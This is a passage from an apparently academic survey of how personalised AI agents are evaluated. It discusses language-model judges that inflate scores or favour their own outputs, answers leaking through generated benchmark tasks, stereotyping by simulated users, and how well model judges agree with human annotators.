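In practice, the judge and the component will often be different models. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had Gemini models judge seven re-rankers based on language models, along with some rankings made directly from human labels. On one set of queries, the best ranking made from human labels scored 0.892 with human assessors, and the best re-ranker, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ranking from human labels scored 0.864 and the re-ranker 0.947.

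The comparison is circular in both directions. When a ranking is made from the same labels that decide the score, no other ranking can score higher, whether those labels come from people or from UMBRELA. The human labels deserve more trust because people are the ones who use search engines.

Only part of the inflation is due to a link between judge and system. Gemini 1.5 Pro also raised the score of plain BM25, from 0.506 to 0.712. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) likewise reports that language models generally grade documents more generously than people do. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini rewrite documents in its own words, the judge didn't grade them any higher. The judge's bias towards related systems therefore seems to come from similar criteria for relevance rather than a preference for machine-written text.

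A model's rank can still depend on whether it judges itself. On a second set of queries, Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked third among the seven re-rankers under human labels, but first when it was the judge. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among eight re-rankers used as judges, which rated themselves highest, followed by other re-rankers from the same family.

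Scores are similarly compressed for systems that write reports with citations. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Insider Knowledge* that systems with a judge-derived filter all scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation quality under automatic scoring, while scores from human assessors on a related task ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

Dietz concludes that a check on a judge stays valid for only a limited time. Researchers may find that a judge agrees well with people about today's systems, few of which contain such a judge. Developers then add one because it helps, and the earlier check no longer applies to the systems being tested. She argues that human judgement is different because developers can't build it into a system in the same way. This is only partly true, since developers can train on old human labels, though not on judgements people haven't yet made.

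### A model that selects memories

A personalised agent with years of records can't read all of them for every request, so many agents use a model to select the relevant ones. This is the same task as grading passages for a search engine, and the benefits can be just as real. Suppose the delivery address on Ines's nine wrap orders is only a room number. A keyword search for "meeting" would miss those orders, but a language model might infer that the room is a meeting room and retrieve them. The agent would then order the wrap because it had more relevant information about Ines.

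The model might instead retrieve her most frequent lunches and pass along only noodle soup. If the same model also wrote the teacher labels, it may have made the same mistake there. The shared error would depend on the record, so it would count towards the personalisation gain.

Planted labels reduce this risk, but a benchmark may still be easier than real use for an agent built with the model that checked the hints. An agent that used GPT-5.4 to select memories in *P-ContextBench* would be searching a record whose hints GPT-5.4 had already checked for clarity. Real messages haven't been checked this way, so the agent might find much less in them.

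In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same model as a judge and inside the systems they tested. They compared 11 ways of storing and retrieving an agent's memories. They used GPT-4o-mini whenever a method needed a helper model to write or organise memories, and also to judge the answers to questions about past conversations. They acknowledge this overlap under the heading "Evaluation coupling".

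Using the label maker to build a method didn't guarantee a good score. With Qwen3-32B as the agent on one set of conversations, a method in which GPT-4o-mini wrote linked notes scored 0.452, while a simple store that needed no helper model scored 0.582. The best method scored 0.683 and used a helper model to build a graph of people, things and their relations. If GPT-4o-mini were strongly biased towards its own output, the linked notes should have scored higher.

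The judge also had a narrower task than deciding what a user would like, because it only compared each answer with a reference answer. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed closely with people on 50 questions of this kind, with a kappa of at least 0.89. Huang, Zhang and colleagues had three other models rescore 595 answers, and the models agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 84 to 93% of them. All three were also OpenAI models, though, and the researchers didn't recompute the ranking of the memory methods with the new scores.

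*Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) includes a more independent check. Four judges from different companies scored three methods on 100 questions, and all four ranked the same method first, so that result is unlikely to be due to one judge's bias. However, changing the judge can't reveal mistakes in the reference answers.

Some of the results in *Harness the Memory* involve no judge. In one test, the agent does tasks in a simulated home, and the simulator determines whether it has completed them. Qwen3-32B completed 32.1% of tasks with a memory method in which a model assesses past attempts and extracts lessons from them, compared with 21.6% when it retrieved memories by keyword. A model's assessments of the agent's past attempts can therefore improve results even without a shared judge.

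Researchers could measure how much a memory selector helps a personalised agent by running the agent twice, once with the label maker selecting memories and once with an unrelated model selecting them, and scoring each run against both the labels and the users' own choices. If the label maker's selections improved scores only against its own labels, they would not have helped the users.

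## Clues that generated tasks give away

If the text of a generated test gives the answer away, an agent can score well without sharing any of the label maker's mistakes. For example, a generator given the planted label "Ines eats nothing messy in meetings" has to write her orders and her request without repeating it.

A generated task can reveal the user's preference if the instruction hints at it or the history shows it too neatly. The user's profile may also make the preference guessable. If the generator describes her as a meticulous accountant, an agent might pick tidy food without reading any of her orders.

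Here is one invented instruction in two versions:

- **Leaking:** "Order lunch for my one o'clock with the clients. I'm wearing a white shirt."
- **Clean:** "Order lunch for my one o'clock with the clients."

The leaking version never mentions tidiness, so a search for the preference's own words would miss the problem. But most people would avoid noodle soup after reading it, whoever had sent it. The clean version could also come from a colleague who always has soup with clients. This suggests writing these instructions so that two users with different right answers could both send the same one.

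### Solving half the question

Test designers had this problem before language models wrote tests. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers built the best-known datasets by giving people a first sentence and asking them to write a second one to fit each label, much as a generator writes a record to fit a planted preference.

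Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to label pairs of sentences using only the second sentence in each pair. It labelled about 67% of the pairs correctly in one dataset and 53% in another, compared with about a third by guessing. The people who wrote the second sentences had often used words such as "nobody" or "never" when they needed a contradiction, for example, so the classifier could identify contradictions from the second sentence alone.

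Nobody can tell whether one sentence contradicts another without reading both, so those scores were clear evidence of a flaw. Personalisation is harder to test this way, because an agent that knows nothing about Ines can still earn points by choosing popular dishes.

### Four tests for leaks

Researchers can look for leaks by taking away part of what the agent normally receives, or by replacing it. A fourth test uses a classifier instead of the agent. In Ines's case, the tests would work as follows:

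| Test | Input | Expected result if personalisation is real | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Her request and the menu | The score falls to what the most popular suitable dish would earn | The score barely falls |
| Another user's record | Her request, the menu and a stranger's orders | The score falls at least as far, and choices move towards the stranger's tastes | The score barely falls |
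| Instruction only | Her request, without a menu | The agent can't name her hidden preference except by luck | The agent often names it |
| Simple classifier | Word counts from many users' requests | It predicts new users' labels no better than always guessing the commonest label | It predicts them clearly better |

The tests are more useful together because they can help locate the clue. If an agent does well without the record but can't name the preference from the instruction alone, the clue may be in the menu. For example, the generator may have described the wrap, which is the correct choice, in detail and given every other dish three words.

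The swapped record works best if it comes from a stranger who would want a different dish after sending the same request. If the stranger has soup at every meeting, an agent that relies on the record will order soup for Ines and lose the point. An agent that still orders the wrap must be relying on something other than the record.

The stranger should also resemble the user in other ways, as in the matched records of *Less Is Personal*. A stranger who never orders lunch would be a poor comparison for Ines, because anyone's lunch history would help the agent more than his.

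The classifier is useful because it only counts words and can't reason about people, for example by inferring that someone might avoid soup to keep a shirt clean. If it can still predict that the answer is a wrap, the generator has probably used "shirt" or some other word mainly for users who want wraps.

### What the tests have found

Tasks built from real data can have the same problem. LaMP, a widely used set of seven personalisation tasks, uses public data about real people. One task is to write the title of a scholarly paper from its abstract, in the style of a particular author. Wang and colleagues criticise LaMP because, according to earlier research they cite, language models can perform competitively on its tasks without the user's history. In the title task, the abstract largely determines a sensible title, whoever wrote the paper.

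#### PTBench passes, with a complication

PTBench, the test of choosing platforms and writing commands for a user, does much better on this check. Huang and colleagues trained versions of their model with different parts of the user record and tested each version on the same kind of input. These are the percentages of requests that it got entirely right:

| User data in training and testing | All users | Users from the training data | New users |
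|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts and history | 26.8% | 27.0% | 26.6% |
| Basic facts only | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.6% |
| History only | 16.1% | 24.3% | 9.7% |
| Neither | 6.7% | 7.8% | 5.9% |

Without any user data, the score fell from 26.8% to 6.7%, so the requests don't give away the whole answer. But the missing data included details no model could guess, such as delivery addresses, so the score would have fallen sharply even if every request had hinted at the user's favourite shop.

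The model is supposed to find the user's preferences in the history, but removing the history lowered its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, or about 20 requests out of 1,083. The model apparently chose platforms almost as well from the request and basic facts such as age and occupation. The requests may have contained clues, because Huang and colleagues gave the generator information about the platforms so that its requests would suit the user's preferred one. Or the model may have learned which platforms GPT-4 Turbo associates with which kinds of people.

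Huang and colleagues report that the model chose platforms poorly when the history was missing from only training or only testing. This suggests that the model uses the history when it has one, but it may have done badly partly because its input changed between training and testing. Platform scores from the versions with matching training and test data would be better evidence.

The history-only results suggest another leak. Given a user's history but no basic facts about them, the model got 24.3% of requests right for users in its training data and 9.7% for new users. It had probably memorised the training users' addresses and other details from the training solutions, and recognised each user by their history.

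#### Vague requests about real habits

In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the AndroidIntent benchmark from two months of phone records from 91 people. They had a GPT model write several vague versions of each original request that left out the user's preference. Annotators then picked the version the user would most plausibly have given, or wrote their own. The correct actions are those the user actually took.

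The vague requests did leave out important information. Six agents lost roughly half or more of their score when given vague requests instead of complete ones, on a measure that gives early mistakes extra weight. Qwen3-VL, for example, fell from 52.9 to 26.6. The best method for using the person's records raised its score to 42.3, recovering about 60% of the loss.

The fall shows that the request doesn't give everything away, and the recovery shows that the records help. But Lyu and colleagues didn't test the agent with another person's records, so the recovery doesn't show that the agent needs this particular person's.

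Selection can make real records too neat as well. Lyu and colleagues looked for requests that closely resembled many earlier ones by the same user, and annotators confirmed that the history supported the preference. This leaves out the many times when people do something new.

#### Checking the hints but not the questions

In *P-ContextBench*, Brown and colleagues use GPT-5.4 to check the generated hints for clarity and leaks. They tell it to flag any fragment that names a fact, uses a close synonym or makes the answer too obvious. Each fact needs at least two supporting fragments, so one careless message shouldn't be enough to reveal it.

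A different check tests whether the questions' answers follow from the facts, whether the questions repeat one another and whether they suit the type of task. A question can pass this check and still give away its answer. In one example, a user who feels fine asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. The expected response advises against it and suggests asking the doctor, which would be good advice for almost anyone.

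The scoring limits how much an agent can gain from these clues, since it must cite evidence from the messages or calendar to get full credit. A run without those logs would show how much credit an agent can get for sensible general advice, but the paper's main results don't include one.

Brown and colleagues also tried to mislead the agents with decoys, which look relevant but concern somebody else. Making decoys 30% of the filler hardly changed accuracy on the harder tasks (50.0% without them and 49.7% with them). They take this as a sign that interpreting the evidence is harder than finding it. The real hints may instead stand out because the generator wrote them to serve as hints. A simple classifier trained to separate hints from filler could help decide between these explanations.

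### Guessing by stereotype

Careful wording doesn't help if the preference follows from the kind of person the generator has invented. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured how strongly language models connect people's attitudes to the groups they belong to. The study used two surveys of real people, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. Four models received demographic descriptions of respondents, such as age, education and political views, and answered the survey questions as those people.

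For each question, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers a group explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

Suppose equal numbers of accountants and builders choose between a wrap and soup. If 60% of the accountants and 40% of the builders choose the wrap, occupation explains 4% of the variation in their choices. If a model generates choices that change those figures to 90% and 10%, occupation explains 64%.

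The models exaggerated the link between political views and other attitudes in the same way. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, compared with up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60 to 69% for models. These are extreme examples, but the median exaggeration for each model and survey was still between 3 and 14 percentage points, leaving out runs with many unusable answers.

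Forced choices can't be the whole explanation for the exaggeration, because it also appeared when the models gave a probability for each possible answer. When forced to choose, a model that always gives a group's most common answer removes the differences within that group, which raises η² even if the model's information about the group is accurate. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

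The stereotypes didn't help the models predict individuals either. On the American survey, a table of the most common answers among people with similar demographics was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the international survey, the table was right about 39% of the time, while the models scored between 17% and 28%.

If a generator makes nearly every accountant a tidy eater, an agent with the same stereotype can guess Ines's preference from her job. It would score well on invented accountants but guess wrong about many real ones. The survey results come from short demographic descriptions, so they don't show how much a generator stereotypes when it first writes a long life story, as in *P-ContextBench*. Researchers could test this by giving an agent only a user's age, job and home town, and comparing its score on invented users with its score on real people.

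Designers can also build in stereotypes. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests browser-operating agents with 44 invented people in four groups. All 11 older users are retired, have a secondary education and live on a household income of $25,000 to $50,000. An agent that recognises one of these traits could safely assume the others, which it couldn't do with real people over 65.

### Assigning preferences at random

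*Arbitrary Preference Mapping* (APM; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) links users' traits to their preferences at random, so stereotypes don't help an agent guess what a user prefers. The benchmark covers only the style of an agent's answers. It has ten user attributes, such as "enthusiastic" and "anxious", which affect how users write, and ten response principles, such as "persuasive" and "casual", which users may like or dislike.

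In the standard version, a random draw links each attribute to one principle and decides whether users with that attribute like it. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one draw and dislike casual ones in the next. The researchers write the links as a table of numbers, C, and the user's attributes as a list, a. The user's preferences are then

p = C a

A judge scores an answer *y* separately on each principle *j*, and the total reward is

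reward = sum over all principles of *pⱼ* × *Jⱼ(y)*

where *Jⱼ(y)* is the judge's score for that principle. Because liking and disliking are equally likely, every entry in C averages zero over many draws. If the agent's answer doesn't depend on C, its expected reward is therefore zero as well. Suppose that the judge gives persuasive answers nine points out of ten, whether they deserve it or not. A persuasive answer earns nine points when the user likes persuasion and loses nine when the user dislikes it, so the judge's bias cancels out on average.

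Spohn and colleagues state this result for agents that ignore the user's history, but the same argument applies to an agent that reads the history perfectly and has no other information about the draw. Cheerful messages can show that Ines is enthusiastic, but they don't show what enthusiastic users want in this draw. The personalisation methods therefore train on 4,000 other users, with scores for how well different answers suit them. They are then tested on 1,000 new users, with two past messages from each. This tests whether a method can learn a rule from many people and recognise who it applies to, which is narrower than working out one person's taste from that person's own choices.

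The most successful of the main methods used a small classifier to read the user's past messages and choose a style instruction for the language model. With Qwen-3.5-27B, its answers beat unpersonalised ones 1.79 times for every loss, or in 64% of the comparisons without a tie. With four past messages instead of two, the ratio rose to 2.21. The ratio was 2.88 when the researchers supplied the right style instruction themselves, so recognising the user's preference was a major difficulty. Methods that looked up similar users had a ratio of about 1.17 with Qwen and no clear benefit with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When unpersonalised answers were compared with one another, wins and losses were almost even, as the mathematics predicts.

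A separate experiment shows why the researchers wanted to cancel the judge's bias. They told Qwen to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no user information. When the judge had no profile to check against, its average score for personalisation rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of ten. When it had a randomly chosen set of attributes instead, the score still rose, from 4.87 to 5.48. Scoring the principles separately and randomly reversing half of them gave 5.52 and 5.42, both close to the neutral midpoint of 5.5.

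This protection makes the benchmark less realistic. In real life, anxious people may prefer gentle answers, and an assistant that used this pattern could help them from the first message, but *APM* doesn't reward it for doing so. Users with the same attributes also have identical preferences within a draw, so there are no individual tastes to discover. *APM* acknowledges that the histories are synthetic and that the principles must be fixed in advance.

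*APM* also leaves clues in the wording of its messages. A language model rewrites ordinary messages to display each user's attribute, and the researchers checked that each attribute produced distinctive pairs of words. The winning method was a text classifier trained on those messages, similar to the simple classifier used in the tests for leaks. The wording is legitimate evidence about the user in *APM*, but real people with an attribute such as enthusiasm may be harder to recognise.

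A benchmark designer could choose Ines's preferred meeting food at random, regardless of her job, and make her past orders reflect it. An agent could then learn the preference from her own record, without training on data from thousands of other users.

### How simulated users write

A generated request with no obvious hint may still be clearer than one a real user would type. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared the opening messages of real users with those of language models playing users. On a measure of how much the vocabulary varies from one message to the next, real users scored 94% and GPT-4o scored 74%, even though GPT-4o's instructions told it to avoid long messages, spread details over several turns and make occasional typing errors.

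The researchers then trained a small Llama model on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Its opening messages were as varied as those of real users. In programming and mathematics conversations, a GPT-4o assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when the trained model replaced GPT-4o as the user. In the paper's example, GPT-4o as the user states the problem directly, while the trained model paraphrases it and the assistant fails.

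Some of that fall could come from the small model explaining tasks badly, so the figure for real people may not be 57.4%. But the direction is plausible. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people took the place of simulated customers, who had been wordier, more polite and more complete in their first messages. A stronger generator won't necessarily write better users, because Naous and colleagues found that better assistants made worse simulators.

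A model-written request can include details that a personalised agent is supposed to infer from what it knows about the user. A real user might type "lunch for 1, clients coming", while a model writing the same request might add that the user needs something easy to eat while presenting.

*PersonaCUABench* shows that simulated users can also reveal very little about themselves. GPT-5.6-terra plays each user from a profile of 37 attributes, with instructions to let the profile show in the messages. A separate run of the same model checked the messages for 11 aspects of the profile. On average, the messages clearly expressed only 15.4% of them, and about a third of the conversations didn't clearly express any. In 11.1% of conversations, the user contradicted the profile. In about half of these contradictions, an expert who was supposed to want every detail asked for a brief answer.

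There is no comparable figure for human users, but one as low as 15.4% may be realistic, because a real person asking for dinner ideas wouldn't mention most facts about their life either. A benchmark only needs the user to reveal the facts that determine the right answer.

*PersonaCUABench* scores task completion against the original instruction, not the profile, so giving GPT-6 Astra the full profile made little difference. Completion fell by 2.7 percentage points on tasks that involved finding information and rose by 2.8 on tasks that involved taking actions, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

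The way users asked mattered much more. Across nine agents, average completion was 68.9% with the original instructions and 44.1% when the simulated users made the requests. Wording had only a small effect on self-bias in *SILENCER*, but these users also changed the content of the requests, leaving out requirements and adding their own. Only 17.1% of the conversations with a lower score lost points solely because the user hadn't mentioned something. In 59.9%, the agent tried to do what the user had asked but got it wrong.

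## Comparisons with the judgements of human annotators

Researchers can check a model's labels by having people do the same labelling. These people are usually paid annotators, who judge what would suit a user they have never met. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues compared people with language models on listing facts about a user, choosing which facts matter to a new request, and judging personalised answers. The real users came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Three annotators judged every item:

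| What the annotators judged | Judgements | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a fact about a user was sound | 5,949 | κ = 0.314 |
| Whether a fact should affect the answer to a request | 11,919 | κ = 0.426 |
| Whether a personalised answer was better than a generic one | 1,101 | κ = 0.310, with partial credit for near misses |

### Listing facts about a user

Llama-3.3-70B read the conversations of 47 WildChat users and 30 invented users from three synthetic benchmarks. It listed 1,983 facts about them, such as a user being a Java developer, and the annotators marked each fact as sound, doubtful or wrong. They found problems with "an additional 22%" of the facts from real conversations. This most likely means 22 percentage points, because Zhang and colleagues also describe the difference between 20% and 40–60% as "20–40% more".

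An agent tested on generated records may therefore seem to understand its user better than it would in real use. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers identified real users. They grouped WildChat conversations by internet address, so people who share a connection would count as one user. They prompted Llama to list as many facts as possible, including ones the user had only implied. That probably produced some of the bad facts, but it doesn't explain why there were more of them in the results from real conversations.

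The annotators flagged 1,225 facts as doubtful or wrong, 868 of them from real conversations. In 53.9% of the flagged cases, Llama had overgeneralised, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. Another 20.3% of the flagged facts lacked evidence, and 16.1% confused the content of a task with the user's own life. After one request involving a fictional cover letter, for example, Llama recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. GPT-5.4 inferred the reasons for the annotators' objections and sorted them into these categories, so the percentages reflect a model's interpretation of those objections.

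Real users weren't automatically more varied than synthetic ones. The researchers measured how much users' facts differed in meaning between users. An unfiltered sample of WildChat users scored 0.656, while the synthetic benchmarks scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706. Many WildChat users only talk about programming, which partly explains the sample's score. A subset of 5,000 WildChat users scored 0.737, but the researchers had selected it for diversity and hadn't done the same with the synthetic users. A large collection of real users does contain enough variety for a diverse test, but the people building the test have to select for it.

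### Choosing which facts matter

The annotators and five models then received 41 requests, each paired with facts about several WildChat users, and decided whether each fact should affect the answer. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60%. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), a blog post from the researchers' own group, Language Interaction Lab, describes the models as over-selecting "by 2–3×".

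The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, but they agreed much less with the annotators:

| Pair | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.597 |
| Two annotators | 0.426 |
| A model and an annotator | 0.300 |

Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark's labels are good. If five models chose which facts about Ines matter for lunch with clients, they would agree partly because they all include too many. A kappa of about 0.6 would not show that their choices were good, even though people agree less than that on such questions.

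The difference in selection rates is enough to keep agreement with people low. If a model marks 50% of the facts and an annotator marks 20%, they can agree on at most 70% of the facts, even if the model includes everything the annotator chose. Chance alone would give 50% agreement, so the highest possible kappa is

(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The limit is 0.29 for a model that marks 60% of the facts. Two models that both mark half the facts have no such limit. The measured average of 0.300 is not far below what these rates allow, so the models seem to differ from people mainly in how readily they mark a fact as relevant.

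The models found most of the facts people considered relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected 84% of the facts that most annotators had marked, but only 37% of its selections were among those facts. For Llama, the figures were 98% and 27%. Keyword search did considerably worse overall than the models, so a model may still be the better choice for picking out an agent's memories.

Part of the disagreement may come from how literally people and models took the instructions, which were to answer yes if a fact would change the response "in ANY way", including its tone or examples. One request was for the difference between a mode and a scale in music, and one fact was that the user is creative. A small Qwen model labelled the fact relevant because the answer could mention creative processes, which is a reasonable reading of the instructions. The annotators seem to have used a stricter standard, which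 is probably better for an assistant.

Zhang and colleagues also selected annotators who agreed with one another fairly well. Seven people took part in a trial, and they removed two whose answers were far from the rest. The three they kept had kappas between 0.4 and 0.6 with one another. People chosen at random would probably have agreed less, and some might have sided with the models. According to a caption in the paper, the annotation screen also displayed the models' votes "for reference". If the annotators saw those votes before answering, the votes may have influenced their answers, and their real disagreement with the models would be larger.

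### Judging the finished answer

To test whether personalisation improved the answers, the researchers had the five models each write responses using only facts that most annotators had called relevant. The annotators and the models compared these with generic answers, in shuffled order to hide which answer was personalised. They gave a separate rating for each fact about the user, from 1 for a strong preference for the generic answer to 5 for a strong preference for the personalised one.

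The 54.6% of personalised answers that the annotators found no better than generic ones included ties, and the average rating was slightly in favour of personalisation. Answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude came out a little above neutral, while those by Qwen and Gemma came out below it. All five models gave higher average ratings than people did:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
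|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Llama inflated its ratings the most, but its ordering of the answers was the closest to the annotators'. A benchmark could therefore use a judge that ranks agents about as well as any other and still greatly exaggerate how much personalisation helps. Zhang and colleagues write that proprietary judges match people better than open-weight ones, which anyone can download, but Llama is an exception. None of the correlations between judges and annotators is strong, though the correlation between annotators was also only 0.325.

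Model judges may also exaggerate differences because they rarely declare a tie. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had people and models compare 175 pairs of conversations and decide which the user would find more satisfying. People answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while GPT-5-mini did so for 7.4% of the pairs and Gemma 4 for 0.6%. If such a judge slightly favours personalised answers, it will record wins in many cases where a user wouldn't care.

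#### Judges that reward explicit mentions

Zhang and colleagues suspected that model judges rate an answer higher for mentioning facts about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...". They used GPT-5.4 to identify the answers that did this. The human annotators rated answers with and without such mentions almost identically, with a gap of 0.03 points, but several of the open-weight judges rated answers with mentions higher.

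The models that mentioned facts most often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions most as judges. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, but it covers only five models, so the rankings are the same except for one swap between neighbours. A random order would match at least that well about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders), or 8% if an equally close match to the reverse order would also have counted as a finding.

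If the pattern holds for more models, it would help explain how self-bias and preference leakage arise in tests of personalisation, because a judge would favour agents that share its habit of mentioning users' tastes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, mentioned facts explicitly in only 5% of its own answers, and as a judge it rated answers with mentions 0.39 points lower. Replacing an open-weight judge with Claude could therefore replace a reward for mentions with a penalty, and neither would match the annotators, who hardly cared either way. GPT-5.4 was closer to the annotators, rating answers with mentions only 0.07 points lower. Both models still rated personalised answers more highly than people did, so the reward for mentions can't be the only cause of inflated ratings.

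### Closer agreement on other questions

In some comparisons, judges agree with annotators much more closely. For *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) collected 419 judgements from nine graduate students in computer science. The students compared two answers for a user with a given profile and picked the one that was "more personalized and useful". The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority in 90.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80.

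This check is more demanding than it first appears, because GPT-OSS-120B had also written training data for some of the models it was judging. Preference leakage could have made its verdicts differ from the students', but it evidently didn't do so very often. However, the question asked which answer was more personalised, so the students and the judge could agree whenever one answer was visibly more tailored. Many of the choices may also have been easy, because the answers came from small models before and after training, and training had raised one model's average score from 5.59 to 7.27 out of ten.

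Judges can also recognise excessive personalisation when their instructions describe it. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two annotators used the same guidelines to score such errors from zero to five. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.87.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) suggests that people aren't always good at this task. On a shared set of 100 scenarios, annotators caught 94.4% of the answers that used too little of what was known about the user, while the best model judge caught 63.9%. But the annotators caught only 56.3% of the answers that used too much of it. The model judges often erred in the opposite direction from the judges that rewarded mentions, classifying 26.6% of the under-personalised answers as over-personalised. Apart from the 26.6%, these percentages are based on only 36 to 40 answers of each kind.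 They do show that a judge's bias can depend on whether it has to choose the better answer or diagnose what is wrong with one.

### Judging actions

An agent's actions usually leave less room for interpretation than its prose. A judge can tell from screenshots whether an agent booked a table for three at half past seven.

In *iPrefBench*, two people checked the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 attempts to complete tasks on a simulated phone. The judge agreed with them on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89) and, in 97.0% of attempts, on whether the whole task had succeeded (kappa 0.94). It agreed with them 93.9% of the time when counting the agents' unnecessary questions. Each person checked a different 50 attempts, so the study did not measure how well people agree with one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash regraded the attempts from the main experiment and agreed with Claude on 95.9% of the criteria.

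Agreement was lower in *iOSWorld* (2026), the earlier benchmark that introduced Jordan Avery. Its judge matched the annotators on 86% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.69. The judge was too lenient in 79 of the 148 disagreements and too strict in 69, so there was little sign of the inflation that Zhang and colleagues found in ratings of text.

Judges and people tend to agree less when the question concerns the user rather than the task. The judge in *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a test of smartphone agents, matched annotators on 94% of fixed steps and 91% of steps that depend on the user's preferences. In the check on *PersonaTrail*, the judge did worst on whether an agent had applied a preference. Annotators also agreed least with each other on that question, and Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for it, compared with 0.91 for task success. For *PersonaCUABench*, Li and colleagues found kappas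 of 0.72 and 0.75 between the judge and two annotators on whether an agent had met a requirement. The kappas ranged from 0.54 to 0.59 on whether a simulated user's messages clearly expressed a trait.

These figures are still much higher than the 0.300 for relevant facts, but the judging tasks differ in more than whether they concern actions or text. The judge in *iPrefBench* receives Jordan's true profile and the hidden details of the request, and its prompt forbids it to rely on its own assumptions. It therefore compares the agent's actions with an answer key, whereas the annotators and models in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what mattered to a user.

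Without such a key, models are much worse at predicting which actions a user will choose. In Balepur and colleagues' study of research assistants, five models did little better than random guessing when they received examples from all users rather than the individual's own past choices.

The answer key itself can be doubtful, as with the durian in *VitaBench 2.0*. In one *iPrefBench* task, Jordan asks for a Japanese dinner, and the agent books a restaurant without choosing a type of seat. *iPrefBench* counts this as an error because Jordan usually picks bar seating at such places. But the past bar bookings quoted in the paper were for two people, and this dinner is for three, who might prefer a table.

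### Judging for somebody else

Annotators can also be wrong about a user. In 2024, Dong and colleagues measured how often, using people's own answers to survey questions as the standard. For 300 questions, three annotators read a demographic description of the respondent and guessed which of two answers that person had given. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3%. Two annotators gave the same answer in only 59.7% of cases, while random guesses would match in about half. Replacing GPT-4's labels with the annotators' majority vote would have reduced the number of wrong labels only slightly.

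GPT-4 was right 94.6% of the time on a dataset where one of the two answers openly reflected something in the person's profile, but only 59.1% of the time on one where it had to predict how people had responded to upsetting news articles. A judge that is very good at matching answers to a profile can therefore still be poor at predicting what the person would say.

The annotators who assessed the WildChat users had richer information than a demographic description, but they were still strangers, and nobody asked the users themselves whether the personalised answers were better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that combining the annotators' answers hides differences between people. The average gap of 0.03 points for explicit mentions could mean that nobody cares about them, or that some people like an assistant to mention what it knows about them and others find it intrusive.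 In the second case, a good personalised agent would need to learn which kind of person it was serving.

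## Studies with the users themselves

Hiring more annotators gives a better estimate of what strangers think a user wants. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two annotators compared each pair of conversations and gave the same answer 47.4% of the time. They agreed with the model judges more often (59.0%), but neither figure measures how often the user would have agreed with the annotators or the judges.

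Ines may be tired of wraps, or today's clients may be old friends who won't mind if she spills soup. She will also know afterwards whether the lunch was good. Her forty orders don't record any of this, so no annotator or model can infer it from them.

### A research assistant tested with and without people

Balepur and colleagues built MyScholarQA, which searches the scientific literature and writes a report to answer a researcher's question. A model uses papers the user selects to write a profile of what the user knows, how they do research, how they write, whom they write for and what they believe. When the user asks a question, a model proposes actions for the report, such as adding a section on metrics. It writes generic actions from the question alone and personalised ones from the question and the profile. The user can correct the profile and choose among the actions before the system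 writes the report.

The researchers first tested MyScholarQA offline. They made 291 test cases by pairing questions from an existing benchmark with the papers of real computer scientists, who took no part in the test. They used 16 metrics to check, among other things, whether the profile contradicted the papers and whether the report's citations supported its claims. MyScholarQA did well. The best model's profile statements were consistent with the papers they cited 97.1% of the time, and the reports beat those of five other systems on three of five measures.

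In this test, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose personalised actions over generic ones 91 to 95% of the time, depending on which model had written the actions. One of the researchers answered a sample of the same comparisons without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with it 93.3% of the time. So the judge was good at the task in its prompt, picking the list of actions that "best matches a user's profile". But a model had written the personalised list from that same profile, so the task only required matching the list to its source.

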